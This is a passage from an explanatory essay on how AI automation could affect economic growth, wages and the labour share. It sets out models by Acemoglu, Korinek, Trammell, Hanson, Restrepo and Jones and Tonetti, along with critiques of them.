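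A defender of the method can reply that the formula can be updated with newer numbers, as Korinek and colleagues did in September 2026. In their substantial scenario for 2030, AI affects 30% of tasks, weighted by wages, and firms use it in 40% of the cases where they could. It cuts the cost of each task where it is used by 36%, which is entered in the formula as 0.45 because savings are measured in logarithms. With a labour share of 60%, the gain is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or 3.2%. That is nearly five times Acemoglu's figure, over six years instead of ten. These are scenarios, not predictions, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them.

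Acemoglu replies that good performance in a demonstration doesn't carry over to complicated professional work. In June 2026 he still expected firms to automate only about 5% of tasks profitably in the near term. He may be right about how slowly firms will change, but his 23% is hard to defend as a ten-year figure when the price of AI is falling.

Research is a more serious omission. The formula counts savings on things the economy already produces, so it leaves out a new drug or a better battery that AI helps to discover. Arnon says his forecast excludes innovation, new products and new kinds of work for people. Aghion and Bunel say their estimate may be a lower bound because AI could permanently raise growth by helping people find ideas. They also caution that although an AI system can suggest millions of new materials, somebody still has to make and test them.

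Korinek and colleagues did include research in their model, but even in their most extreme scenario, faster discovery raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030. Research is still slowed by physical work, and new knowledge takes decades to accumulate. They describe the result as likely a lower bound, and their model leaves out some of the ways in which better AI could speed up the research that produces better AI. The estimate is a reasonable guide to how much new science could add to growth over five years, but a much weaker guide over thirty.

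Some of the factors these estimates leave out would lower them. Aghion and Bunel point out that US growth slowed after about 2005 even as smartphones and social networks spread. One explanation is that a few large technology companies came to dominate their markets and discouraged new firms from entering. Those companies already control much of the data and computing power that AI needs.

### Why the formula can't be stretched to general AI

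If general AI is modelled by raising the share of tasks to 100%, Acemoglu's saving of 14.4% gives a one-time productivity gain of 14.4%. Spread over ten years, that gain is about 1.4% a year, after which it adds no further growth. Forecasters who expect general AI to bring growth of 30% a year are clearly using a different method.

One problem is that the saving is estimated from experiments in which AI helped people work faster, so it is weak evidence about machines that do the work alone. The formula is also an approximation for small changes. Korinek and colleagues warn that it may not be accurate enough for their more extreme scenarios, so they solve their model exactly instead. In the MIT Stone Center's comparison, though, the formula overstates the TFP gain in the most extreme of these scenarios by only about one percentage point.

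Capital makes a much bigger difference. A forecast of TFP leaves out growth in labour and capital. In the extreme scenario, AI raises TFP by 13.4% by 2030 but GDP by 32%, mainly because firms add much more capital to run the tasks that AI has taken over. People still do more than half of cognitive work at that point. If machines could do all work, firms could keep expanding the workforce by buying more machines, and a formula that takes the inputs as given would miss most of the resulting growth. The formula also takes the pace of research as given, though general AI could also do research.

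Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that for huge productivity gains from automation, "we really, really need something close to AGI". He would rather see AI that lets workers offer new services, and he doubts that AGI is near because current models do badly at too many parts of real jobs. His forecast of 0.55% is therefore conditional on AI staying narrow for the next ten years.

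## Why would AI that can do all work change the kind of growth?

With narrow AI, investment still has diminishing returns because the amount of equipment grows while the number of workers stays fixed. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, gives the example of a third hammer, which is less useful than the first two because a worker has only two hands.

Suppose instead that machines can do everything workers do, including building more machines. A firm that doubles its machines then doubles both its equipment and its workforce, so its output doubles. Adding machines brought diminishing returns only because the workforce stayed the same size. When reinvestment expands the workforce too, saving alone can keep an economy growing at a steady rate, and better technology can make growth accelerate.

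### Growth from reinvestment alone

Trammell and Korinek write the simplest version of this economy as

Y = AK + BL

where Y is output, K is the number of machines and L is the number of workers. Each machine produces A a year and each worker produces B. The plus sign means that machines can produce without any workers at all. If one unit of output buys one machine, A is also the number of new machines that a machine could build in a year.

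Suppose people save a fraction s of output, and a fraction d of the machines wears out each year. The stock of machines then grows at the rate

sA − d + sBL/K

The last term is the part of workers' output that goes into new machines. It becomes negligible as K grows, which leaves sA − d. This doesn't fall as machines accumulate, so growth doesn't slow to zero as it does in Solow's model.

If A is 0.5 and, each year, people save 30% of output and 5% of machines wear out, long-run growth is 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.05, or 10% a year, even without new inventions. The table starts with an economy in which workers produce 60 of every 100 units of output and are assumed to earn what they produce.

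| Year | Output | Workers' income | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 10 | 307 | 60 | 20% |
| 20 | 845 | 60 | 7% |
| 30 | 2,238 | 60 | 3% |
| 50 | 15,231 | 60 | 0.4% |

Workers earn as much in year 50 as at the start, but the economy is about 150 times as large, so their share of it has fallen almost to zero.

The growth rate depends heavily on A, the yearly output per unit of machines. If A were 0.15, saving 30% of output would add 4.5% to the stock of machines each year while wear removed 5%, so the machines couldn't sustain growth by themselves. If A were 1, the stock and output would grow by 25% a year. Machines that can do all work therefore bring rapid growth only if they can also reproduce quickly, along with the mines, chip factories and power stations they depend on.

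In this economy, steady improvement in technology makes the growth rate itself rise, which is called superexponential growth. If engineers improve the machines by 2% a year, A doubles every 35 years, and growth rises from 10% to 25% after 35 years and to 55% after 70. The labour share falls to zero even faster than in the table. Today, steady improvement in technology produces only steady growth. Trammell and Patel take this as evidence that labour still limits output, because otherwise each improvement could permanently raise the growth rate.

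Inventors would also have more reason to improve the machines. In the essay's example, an economy has 100 workers and 1,000 robots that are each as productive as a worker. Making the robots 1% more efficient is worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% more efficient.

People might save less in response to such growth, since they could expect to be much richer later. But the return on saving rises with A. Trammell and Korinek find that under standard assumptions about how people weigh the present against the future, saving can't fall fast enough to stop the acceleration. Saving could fall fast enough if people became less and less willing to postpone consumption as they got richer.

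### From helping workers to replacing them

The equation assumes that machines can replace workers. Hanson (2001), in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, modelled how an economy in which machines mostly help workers could become one in which machines replace them.

In his model, each job makes the others more valuable. When computers do some jobs cheaply, people in the remaining jobs produce more and earn more. But firms replace a person with a computer once the computer is cheaper. This happens first in the jobs where people have the smallest advantage over computers, then in jobs where their advantage is larger. Wages can rise for a long time while computers do few jobs, and later fall about as fast as computer prices.

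Hanson then made assumptions he considered conservative. Population grows by 1.5% a year, general technology improves by 1% a year, and computer prices halve every two years. Labour has a weight of 25% in production and computers 2%. Most of the rest is other capital, in which he included education. This economy grows by 4.3% a year and doubles in 16 years. When machines can replace workers, labour's 25% weight shifts to computers. Growth then rises to 45% a year, and the economy doubles in 18 months.

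About nine-tenths of that 45% comes from falling computer prices, which may not keep falling so fast. Thompson and colleagues cite figures showing that the quality-adjusted price of microprocessors fell by 48% a year from 1994 to 2004, but by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. If prices fell by 8% a year, Hanson's formula would give growth of about 14% after the switch, which is still more than four times the average growth of US GDP since 1947.

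Hanson also modelled an economy in which people keep some jobs, for example because customers see status in having a human servant. If people kept a fifth of labour's old weight, the economy would double in 27 months instead of 18. In another version, where technology improved with experience, shifting less than one percentage point of weight from people to computers cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. A model this sensitive to small changes would be a poor basis for forecasts, and Hanson preferred the simpler version.

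Rising wages can also cause the switch, even if machines never get cheaper. If a robot costs $200,000 a year and a worker's $60,000 salary rises 2% a year, the robot becomes cheaper after about 60 years. Trammell and Korinek, who develop this point from Hanson's work, conclude that a period of rapid growth will probably come eventually if machines can do all work at any finite cost. The argument is weaker if people still build and maintain the robots, because higher wages would then make robots more expensive too.

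### The limit set by land and resources

Machines also need space, metals and energy, which people can't multiply as easily as machines. Trammell and Korinek group these together as "land" and, in their main case, assume that its share of income stays constant. This turns accelerating growth back into steady growth, at a rate of

growth of technology ÷ income share of the fixed input

The formula works because each improvement sets off rounds of reinvestment. Today the main fixed input is labour. If it earns 67% of income, capital earns 33%. When technology improves by 1%, output rises by 1%, and capital eventually rises by 1% too. The extra capital raises output by another 0.33%. That pays for more capital, which adds 0.11%, and so on. These increases add up to 1.5%, so an economy whose technology improves by 1% a year grows by 1.5% a year.

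If machines can do all work, land is the only fixed input left. With a land share of 5%, the rounds are 1%, 0.95%, 0.90% and so on, and they add up to 20%, so the same 1% improvement in technology now supports growth of 20% a year. Growth would be 10% a year with a land share of 10%, and 50% a year with a land share of 2%.

An economy could take a very long time to reach growth of 20% a year. If the earlier economy that grows by 10% a year also had a 5% land share and 1% technology growth, it would be growing by about 14% a year after 50 years and 16% after 100, ignoring what its workers produce. The 20% figure is therefore a poor guide to growth in the first decades after full automation.

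Land's share of income might not stay at 5%. If resources and machines are complements, as food and other goods are, resources will take a growing share of income as machines multiply, and growth will slow. Trammell and Korinek think this is unlikely to matter soon. Natural resources earn less than 5% of income today, and the world uses less than one five-thousandth as much energy as reaches the Earth's surface in sunlight.

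Fast growth would use up that room quickly. If energy use grew as fast as output in the economy just described, it would be 5,000 times as high in roughly 70 years, before growth reached 20%. Machines could become more efficient or work in space, but the calculation suggests that such growth on Earth could last decades rather than centuries.

### Computing power as the workforce

Restrepo reaches a similar result. He defines AGI as the ability to replace people in every kind of valuable work using a finite amount of compute, and he assumes that compute keeps growing without limit.

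He divides work into two types. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, delivering goods and doing science, has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or else it becomes ever more valuable. Supplementary work, which he suggests includes hospitality, crafts and perhaps academic economics, can stay at the same level without holding the economy back. With enough compute, firms automate all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people.

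This is compatible with the principle behind Simon's forecast, David Ricardo's comparative advantage, under which machines and people should each do what they are relatively best at. Suppose computers produced energy and people delivered goods. As compute grew, energy would become plentiful while deliveries stayed the same. Eventually, using a little more compute for deliveries would be worth more than using it to produce more energy. People could go on delivering goods, but computers would deliver them too.

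In Restrepo's model, once AI can do all work, output grows at the same rate as compute. If compute grows by 30% a year, so does output. Automating science raises growth further, but growth doesn't become explosive unless compute grows explosively too.

The cost of compute sets a ceiling on wages. If $30 of compute can replace an hour of an electrician's work, no employer will pay the electrician more than $30 an hour. Pay doesn't fall to zero, because an employer who uses compute for wiring can't use that compute for something else. Firms haven't automated supplementary work because paying people to do it costs less than the compute that could replace them.

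The labour share therefore depends on how much compute there is relative to people. If AGI needed as much compute as a human brain, the world's computers in 2023 could have replaced at most 100,000 people. Trammell and Korinek cite a doubling time of ten months for the computing power of Nvidia's chips. At that pace, there would be enough compute to replace all eight billion people between 2037 and 2042, and the labour share would then shrink quickly.

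Restrepo argues that workers as a group would still earn at least as much as in an economy without AGI. Suppose a small group moved to a zone without AGI, where they produced things in the old way and earned their old wages. If they could earn more there, in a competitive economy they would already have moved, so total wages outside the zone can't be lower. Some workers can still lose, because the argument applies only to the total.

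Thompson and colleagues don't think this argument settles the matter. Restrepo's starting point is an economy with no automation by computers, so workers could be better off than in that economy but worse off than they are today. Restrepo also acknowledges that the zone would need land and materials, and that the owners of AI could outbid it for them. If those owners gained enough political power, wages might no longer reflect what workers add to output.

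They object that Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. If hardware and algorithms stop improving, twice the compute costs twice as much, and firms might stop buying more long before they have automated every bottleneck. Restrepo's result is best read as describing what follows if compute keeps growing, because he doesn't explain why it would.

He describes two paths to AI that can do all work. If compute is the scarce input, firms automate gradually and wages adjust smoothly. If algorithms are the obstacle, compute is already plentiful when a breakthrough comes, so firms automate a task immediately and the people who used to do it can suddenly lose much of their pay.

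### Why wages could rise or fall

Full automation would raise output and reduce the labour share. Wages depend on both, and theory doesn't settle which effect is larger. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Trammell found that the answer depends heavily on assumptions about how closely machines resemble workers and whether doubling all the workers and machines would double output.

Adding robots is much like adding immigrants, a comparison that Trammell and Korinek also use. If the newcomers have the same skills as everyone else, and the country builds enough equipment for them, output per person and wages stay the same. If their skills are a little different, everyone can gain by specialising, and wages rise on average. If they crowd onto limited land, each person produces less and wages fall.

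Even slight differences between people and machines can have a large effect. The next table assumes that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is two, so machines can produce everything alone but still make workers more productive.

| What machines could produce alone | Total output | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 100 | 121 | 11 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 10,201 | 101 | 1% |

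Wages rise about fiftyfold while the labour share falls to 1%. Trammell argues that a kilowatt-hour of electricity would become valuable if it could do a person's work. He is replying to the many people who expect wages to fall because nobody will pay them a decent wage if a robot can do the same job for a kilowatt-hour. A large influx of robots does push down pay in a single industry, but across the whole economy it reliably does so only if something else, such as land, is in short supply.

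In Trammell and Korinek's model, if land's share of income is 5% and technology improves only the machines, wages still rise as long as the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below 20. If machines are perfect substitutes for labour, wages eventually fall towards zero. Wages fall in Hanson's model for a related reason, which is that he assumed doubling every input would raise output by only about 70%.

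Wages can also fall without any shortage of land, because workers need equipment. If investors earn more from fully robotic factories than from tractors for human farmers, the farmers will have fewer tractors and produce less. One of Trammell and Korinek's examples assumes that capital earns a third of income in the part of the economy that employs people. In that example, wages rise only if the technology that helps workers improves at least half as fast as the robots. Workers in Restrepo's zone would face the same problem, since they would have to compete with robot factories for investment.

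Other economists have been more optimistic. Caselli and Manning (2019), in *Robot Arithmetic*, found that under assumptions they consider plausible, new technology is unlikely to lower wages for all workers. Average wages rise if investment goods such as machines get cheaper relative to consumer goods, as they have been doing. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the falling labour share accounted for 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. They think more automation would raise wages in all twelve industrialised countries they studied. But in their model, wages are highest at a particular labour share, and automation that pushes the share below that level lowers wages. Their estimates support some further automation but provide little evidence about a labour share near zero.

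At the other extreme, Barnett (2025) warns in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that wages could fall below what a person needs to live on. On the podcast Empiricrafting, the economist Seth Benzell gave a 70% chance that real wages will be higher a century after AGI. After discussing Restrepo's paper, he raised his estimate only to 71%, which suggests that the theory can't settle much.

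People who owned machines would also depend less on wages. Trammell and Patel note that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and that 42% owned no stocks in 2022. If nearly all income went to the owners of capital, those people would gain little without redistribution or higher wages.

### Would people move to new tasks?

So far, people have found other work when machines took over their jobs. *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) includes this process in a growth model. With capital held fixed, automation reduces employment and the labour share, and may reduce wages. Creating new tasks in which people have the advantage has the opposite effects. The labour share can hold steady if new tasks appear about as fast as machines take over old ones.

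The history is a good reason to distrust forecasts that count how many of today's tasks AI can do. An economy could automate every task on a list made in 2026 and still employ people in jobs nobody had thought of when the list was made. Trammell and Korinek accept this and say such counts may substantially underestimate how far away full automation is.

They don't think new jobs can protect labour forever, because people have a finite set of physical and mental abilities. A web developer's job is new, but it relies on reading, reasoning, typing and working with others. Weavers could become factory clerks because looms couldn't read. Once machines have all the abilities that people use at work, they can do new jobs as well as old ones.

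People might keep an advantage if they learned faster than machines. If a person could learn a new task in a month and machines took two years, firms would need people for the newest tasks, even though machines eventually learned every task. This is plausible for today's AI, which needs far more data than a person to learn many skills. But it would mean that there was always some work machines couldn't yet do. The disagreement is therefore more about whether machines will ever be able to do all work than about what would happen if they could.

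### Work that customers want a person to do

People could also stay in demand because customers care who does the work. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas calls this kind of work the relational sector. It includes live performance and handmade goods, and he expects it to include much of teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality. He argues that as AI makes other things cheap, people will spend more of their money in this sector.

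Some of his evidence comes from what richer households buy. In 2022 the top fifth of US households spent 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth, and the gap was wider for eating out, entertainment and education. He also cites an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Making a print exclusive raised its value by 44% if a human had made it, but by only 21% if AI had been involved. The experiment is better evidence about art than about nursing, where a patient may care more about the quality of the treatment than about whether a human provides it.

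In principle, people could end up spending almost all their money on human work, even if machine-made goods can give them far more satisfaction. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell imagines people who get up to ten units of satisfaction from machine-made goods and at most one from human work. The supply of human work is limited, while machine-made goods keep multiplying and each extra one adds less satisfaction. People with one unit of each spend 9% of their money on human work. That share rises to 52% when they have five units of machine-made goods and 99% when they have ten.

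Trammell nevertheless expects the labour share to fall towards zero, mainly because people keep inventing new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and spend the rest of their income on singers. Instead, their descendants bought cars and phones. In the United States today, wages in arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6% of GDP. Human services also take up the customer's time, so even a free concert has to compete with whatever machines can offer that evening.

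Imas replies that he expects the relational sector to remain a substantial part of rich economies, though he isn't predicting a steady or rising labour share. Nearly 50 million Americans already work in the kinds of services he has in mind. But most customers now rely on people for these services because no machine can provide them, so the figure doesn't show how many would still choose a human teacher or nurse if a machine were better and cheaper.

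Statisticians measure consumption growth by weighting each product's growth by its share of spending. If 99% of spending went on human work that couldn't expand, a 10% increase in machine-made goods would raise measured consumption by only about 0.1%. The number of machines could then grow explosively, and people could earn most of the income from consumer spending, while total consumption barely grew.

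## How much work must be automated before growth takes off?

Forecasters need to know what happens to growth when machines can do half of all work, or 95% of it, as well as in the extreme case of full automation. Growth might stay ordinary until machines take over the last few tasks and then change abruptly, or it might speed up a little with each task they take over. The outcome depends mostly on how much the economy relies on the tasks that machines still can't do.

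### Why the remaining tasks become expensive

Musicians need as many hours to perform a string quartet as they did in 1800, while factory workers now produce far more per hour. Orchestras have to raise musicians' pay anyway, or the musicians would leave for better-paid work, so concerts keep getting more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. Aghion, Jones and Jones applied it to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). If tasks are complements, the ones that machines can't do take up a growing share of spending and limit growth.

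In the earlier example with two equally important tasks and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the person's task starts at 50% of spending. Its share rises to 91% when the machine does ten times as much of its own task, and to 99% when it does a hundred times as much. By then, improving the machine further hardly helps, because it lowers the cost of a task that accounts for only 1% of spending.

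The same process can benefit the people who do the remaining work. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them and they earn more. Charles Jones's explanation is that radiologists do much more than read scans. He expects wages to fall in jobs where AI can do every task, such as driving for Uber. In *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026), Benjamin Jones, who wrote the 2019 paper with Aghion and Charles Jones, also argues that bottlenecks could make automation good for workers.

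Automation still raises output, partly because it lets people concentrate on fewer tasks. Suppose 100 workers are spread evenly across 50 tasks, and the economy needs all 50 in fixed proportions. If machines take over ten tasks and can do as much of each as the economy needs, the other 40 get 2.5 workers each instead of two, and output rises by 25%. If machines took over 2% of the remaining tasks every year, output per worker would rise by about 2% a year. Automation could therefore continue for a century while growth stayed steady. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, automation can keep the economy growing even though machines and people never get better at any particular task.

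Machines take over new tasks, but they also improve at the tasks they already do. Jones and Liu (2022), in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, describe a "tug of war" between these two kinds of progress. Capital's share of income rises when machines take over more tasks and, if capital and labour are complements, falls when machines get better at their existing ones. If the two forces roughly balance, both the capital share and the growth rate can stay steady while machines do more and more of the work.

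### What unlimited machines would add

Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. Call those tasks A and the remaining tasks R. The formula for combining tasks then has two terms:

Y^ρ = α_A·Y_A^ρ + α_R·Y_R^ρ

Because tasks are complements, ρ is negative, so the first term shrinks to zero as Y_A grows without limit. In a competitive economy, each term's fraction of the total equals the share of spending on those tasks. If the A tasks accounted for a share s of costs beforehand, the R term made up 1 − s of the total, and it is now all that remains. New output Y′ therefore satisfies

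(Y′/Y)^ρ = 1 − s

and since ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

Y′/Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The table shows how many times larger output becomes. Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3 as their main case.

| Share of costs, s | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1 million |
| 99.9% | 19 | 1,000 | 1 billion |

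The 2% row represents software. The 33% row is a rough figure for all the work people could do remotely on a computer, which Jones and Tonetti take to be half of what workers earn. Unlimited work of that kind would raise output by 19% if the elasticity σ is 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti report 18%). Spread over ten years, this adds less than two percentage points a year to growth. In a more recent calculation, reported by Conversable Economist, Jones puts cognitive work at 50% of inputs and still gets a gain of only 19%, which is consistent with a σ of 0.2.

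In the σ = 0.3 column, there is no apparent threshold until s reaches 100%, when output has no limit. But output rises very steeply as s approaches 100%. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds more output than going from 0% to 99%. These are all level effects, though a large one could look like a new growth regime for a generation. If the sevenfold gain at 99% arrived over twenty years, it would add about ten percentage points a year to growth.

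The formula holds the amount of all other work fixed, so it leaves out what displaced workers could produce in other jobs. Suppose cognitive labour, other labour and capital each earn a third of income. If all the cognitive workers moved to the other labour tasks and did them as well as the people already there, output would rise by 48% instead of 19%. A programmer can't quickly become a good electrician, so the gain would probably be between these two figures for some years. Firms could raise the gain further by building more equipment for the remaining tasks.

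### How much of past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti chose many of the numbers in their forecast to match the past. They divide TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital share × machines' lead

The baseline is growth from people getting better at their tasks and from other sources, such as better products. The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. In US private business, total factor productivity grew 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023, and capital earned 35% of income on average. Official statistics don't report the baseline or the lead, so Jones and Tonetti had to estimate how quickly machines had taken over tasks.

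Researchers used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to measure automation in each sector. For each one, the tool first listed 100 to 150 essential tasks that people could in principle do and that existed both in 1950 and recently. It then estimated, at roughly ten-year intervals, how much of each task firms had automated. By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, and took over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year.

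With σ at 0.3, concentrating workers on fewer tasks at that pace would make labour 2.4% more productive each year (1.7% divided by 0.7). The actual increase, on the measure that fits their model, was 2.3%. That leaves a baseline of about −0.1%, so machines must account for essentially all TFP growth, with a lead of at least 3.6 percentage points a year. This lower bound assumes that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. Jones and Tonetti defend the assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as arithmetic, tend to be easy for machines, while tasks people find easy, such as walking and seeing, tend to be hard for them.

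They then imagined that firms had stopped giving machines new tasks in 1950, while the machines kept improving at their old ones. TFP growth up to 2023 would have been 87% lower. The old tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero, so the machines' continued improvement would have added very little to growth.

The weak point is the use of ChatGPT to estimate past rates of automation. Few historical records could show what fraction of warehouse tasks, for example, firms had automated in 1957, and a language model can produce a plausible number whether or not good evidence exists. In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results and said they planned to improve on it. If the true rate of automation is half of ChatGPT's estimate, the machines' minimum lead falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. Jones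 and Tonetti's March draft gives no figure for the lost growth.

The 87% also depends on σ. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134% if σ is 0.5, which would mean that productivity would have fallen without automation. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave in February, puts automation's contribution to past growth at around half. It seems safe to conclude that automation mattered a lot, but the evidence doesn't support a figure nearly as precise as 87%.

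The 81% figure may be more informative, because if it is even roughly right, machines already do four-fifths of the tasks on the list, in an economy that still grows by about 2% a year and pays more than half its income to workers. But the list leaves out kinds of work that people have invented since 1950. Jones and Tonetti treat these as new ways of doing old tasks, partly because every task in their model is essential, so adding a new one can easily make the economy poorer.

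### Simulating the next century

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Output funds research, research produces ideas, and ideas improve machines, which lets firms automate more tasks in both production and research. They consider three possibilities for the long run.

In one scenario, machines never learn to do a few essential tasks, perhaps running a kindergarten or caring for a patient with dementia overnight. Growth speeds up for a long time but eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year by introspection. In another, machines can do every task by some date, and growth explodes as in the models of full automation. In the intermediate scenario, people always have some tasks, but their share shrinks towards zero.

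How soon the three long-run cases diverge depends on how fast machines improve. If AI continues the historical pattern, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 in the March 2026 draft. Slides Jones presented in May show 2.6%, with income per person in 2060 only 15% above its old trend. The three cases are indistinguishable for about 75 years, so an economist watching GDP couldn't tell whether the economy was heading for explosive growth or near-stagnation.

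The other simulation assumes that all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry did between 1987 and 2017, with a lead of 9.5 points a year. Growth approaches 10% by 2040 in the March draft and reaches 13% in the May slides. Income per person in 2040 is then 3.2 times what the old trend would have given. In the March draft, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must keep doing some essential tasks. Since infinite income is impossible, something the model leaves out, such as land or energy, would have to slow growth first.

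The fast simulation begins in 2020 with growth already at 4.7%, which didn't happen, so its dates need correcting. It is better read as a projection that growth would reach 13% about twenty years after machines everywhere began improving like computers. If that began in 2027, growth would do so in the late 2040s.

Jones and Tonetti found that growth can also take off while people still have work to do. In the middle case, the outcome depends on a number they call Φ, which measures how strongly extra output feeds back, through ideas and better machines, into more output. If Φ is below one, growth per person eventually settles at

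Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ)

With the population growing by 1% a year, long-run growth is 1% a year if Φ is 0.5, 9% if it is 0.9, and 19% if it is 0.95. If Φ is above one, growth accelerates without limit. The March draft puts Φ at 0.95 if AI continues the past and 2.06 if machines improve like computers. In the first case, growth would take well over a century to reach 19% a year.

There is a threshold for the strength of the feedback rather than for the share of tasks automated, and crossing it needn't produce a visible jump in growth. Latham-Proença (2026), a technical note published by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, also finds that growth rises gradually, using a simpler model in which the cost of automation falls steadily and machines take over more of a long list of necessary tasks.

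### When machines are scarcer than the work they could do

These calculations mostly assume that there are enough machines. In the simplest version of their model, Jones and Tonetti assume that firms use machines for every task machines can do. That might not be true soon after a breakthrough. AI could learn to do 90% of tasks within a few years, but the chips and robots needed to do all that work could take decades to build. In the meantime, people would keep doing work that machines could do.

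Suppose machines can do a share b of all tasks, every task is equally important, and each machine can do as much work as one person. Let K be the number of machines and L the number of people. If machines did every task they could and people did the rest, the amount of work per task would be proportional to K/b for the machines' tasks and L/(1 − b) for the people's.

If K/b is larger, machines are plentiful and people's tasks are the weak links. If L/(1 − b) is larger, the tasks that machines can do are the scarce ones, so firms assign some people to them until every task gets the same amount of work. One more machine then adds exactly as much to output as one more person. Rearranging the inequality shows that this happens whenever

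b > K/(K + L)

so machines and people are interchangeable at the margin if the share of tasks that machines can do exceeds their share of the combined workforce.

An example economy has 100 people, 50 machines and 100 tasks, and machines can do 90 of the tasks. If people did only the other ten, there would be ten people on each, while the 90 automatable tasks would have just over half a machine each. Firms do better by spreading people and machines evenly, so that each task has 1.5 workers or machines. Fifteen people then do the tasks that only people can do, and the other 85 work alongside the machines. The next table shows what happens as firms add machines, if σ is 0.3. It gives pay relative to what one person could produce without machines.

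| Machines | Output | Pay per person | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 150 | 1 | 67% |
| 300 | 400 | 1 | 25% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 1 | 10% |
| 1,800 | 1,730 | 6 | 36% |
| 9,000 | 2,640 | 25 | 96% |
| Unlimited | 2,680 | 27 | 100% |

Until there are 900 machines, this economy behaves as if machines could do everything. Each new machine adds as much output as the last, pay is flat, and the labour share falls. After that, everyone works on the ten tasks that machines can't do, and those tasks limit output. Pay rises sharply, and adding machines contributes less and less to growth. If output grew by 10% a year, the first stage would last about twenty years from the point where there are 50 machines, long enough for a forecaster to mistake it for a permanent change.

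The length of that stage depends heavily on b. With 100 people, it ends when output reaches 200 if machines can do half of all tasks, 1,000 if they can do 90%, and 10,000 if they can do 99%. Rapid growth can therefore begin well before full automation if AI learns tasks faster than firms can build machines, but it can't last unless AI keeps learning the remaining tasks. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh build their scenarios for the transition around this race between automation and capital accumulation.

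Whether automation raises wages also depends on the amount of capital per worker. Autor and Kausik prove that, in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, this amount alone determines the labour share at which wages are highest. The same automation could therefore raise wages in an economy with a lot of capital per worker and lower them in one with little.

### The case against slow growth

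In Jones and Tonetti's model, a new idea improves machines at every task according to a fixed pattern. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, instead expects inventors to concentrate on bottlenecks, because they would earn the most there. For example, if a shortage of electricians were delaying every data centre in the country, a machine that could do the wiring would be very valuable.

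This criticism of the model is fair, though the incentive to automate expensive work isn't new. Childcare and nursing have been expensive for decades, and machines still do little of either. Jones and Tonetti estimate the automation rate from history, which reflects past efforts to automate expensive work, so their forecast already includes some of this effect. The forecast would be too low if AI made those efforts more successful than before.

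Coey also suggests adding digital workers as a third input, since investors could increase their number much faster than the number of people. On its own, this wouldn't change much, because Jones and Tonetti already count an AI system that does a person's task as capital. It would matter if digital workers could move between tasks as people do. One advance could then automate hundreds of tasks at once, whereas in the model machines gradually take over a list of tasks.

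AI could also widen a bottleneck without removing it. Jones and Tonetti assume that a machine either does a task or doesn't, so in their model better software never makes a nurse faster at the tasks nurses still do. Coey points out that people often work with AI on the same task. If an AI assistant let each nurse look after twice as many patients, the limit that nursing puts on output would be twice as high, even though no machine had replaced a nurse.

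Coey's broadest objection is to relying on data from the past 40 years or more, even though the most important news about AI comes from the past three to five. A July 2026 post on the blog Bayesian Investor makes the same objection and gives a competing forecast of at least 30% growth by 2040. The post argues that AI systems became general-purpose learners about a decade ago, too recently to show up in Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023. It predicts that robots will outperform people by about 2030 at whatever physical tasks growth requires. People might still care for dementia patients or play professional sport, but an economy could expand quickly without more of either. The weak links would then be things like energy, and the elasticity between human and machine tasks would no longer matter much.

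This is mainly a disagreement about robots, since Jones and Tonetti's model also produces explosive growth once machines can do every essential task. The 2030 date looks too early. Self-driving cars, Jones's example of slow progress, are still spreading more than twenty years after driverless cars completed a desert race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. But the slow simulation is also hard to accept as a central forecast, because it assumes that AI will change the pace of automation no more than earlier machines did. Jones and Tonetti describe their two simulations as extremes and expect something in between.

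### How well economists know the elasticity

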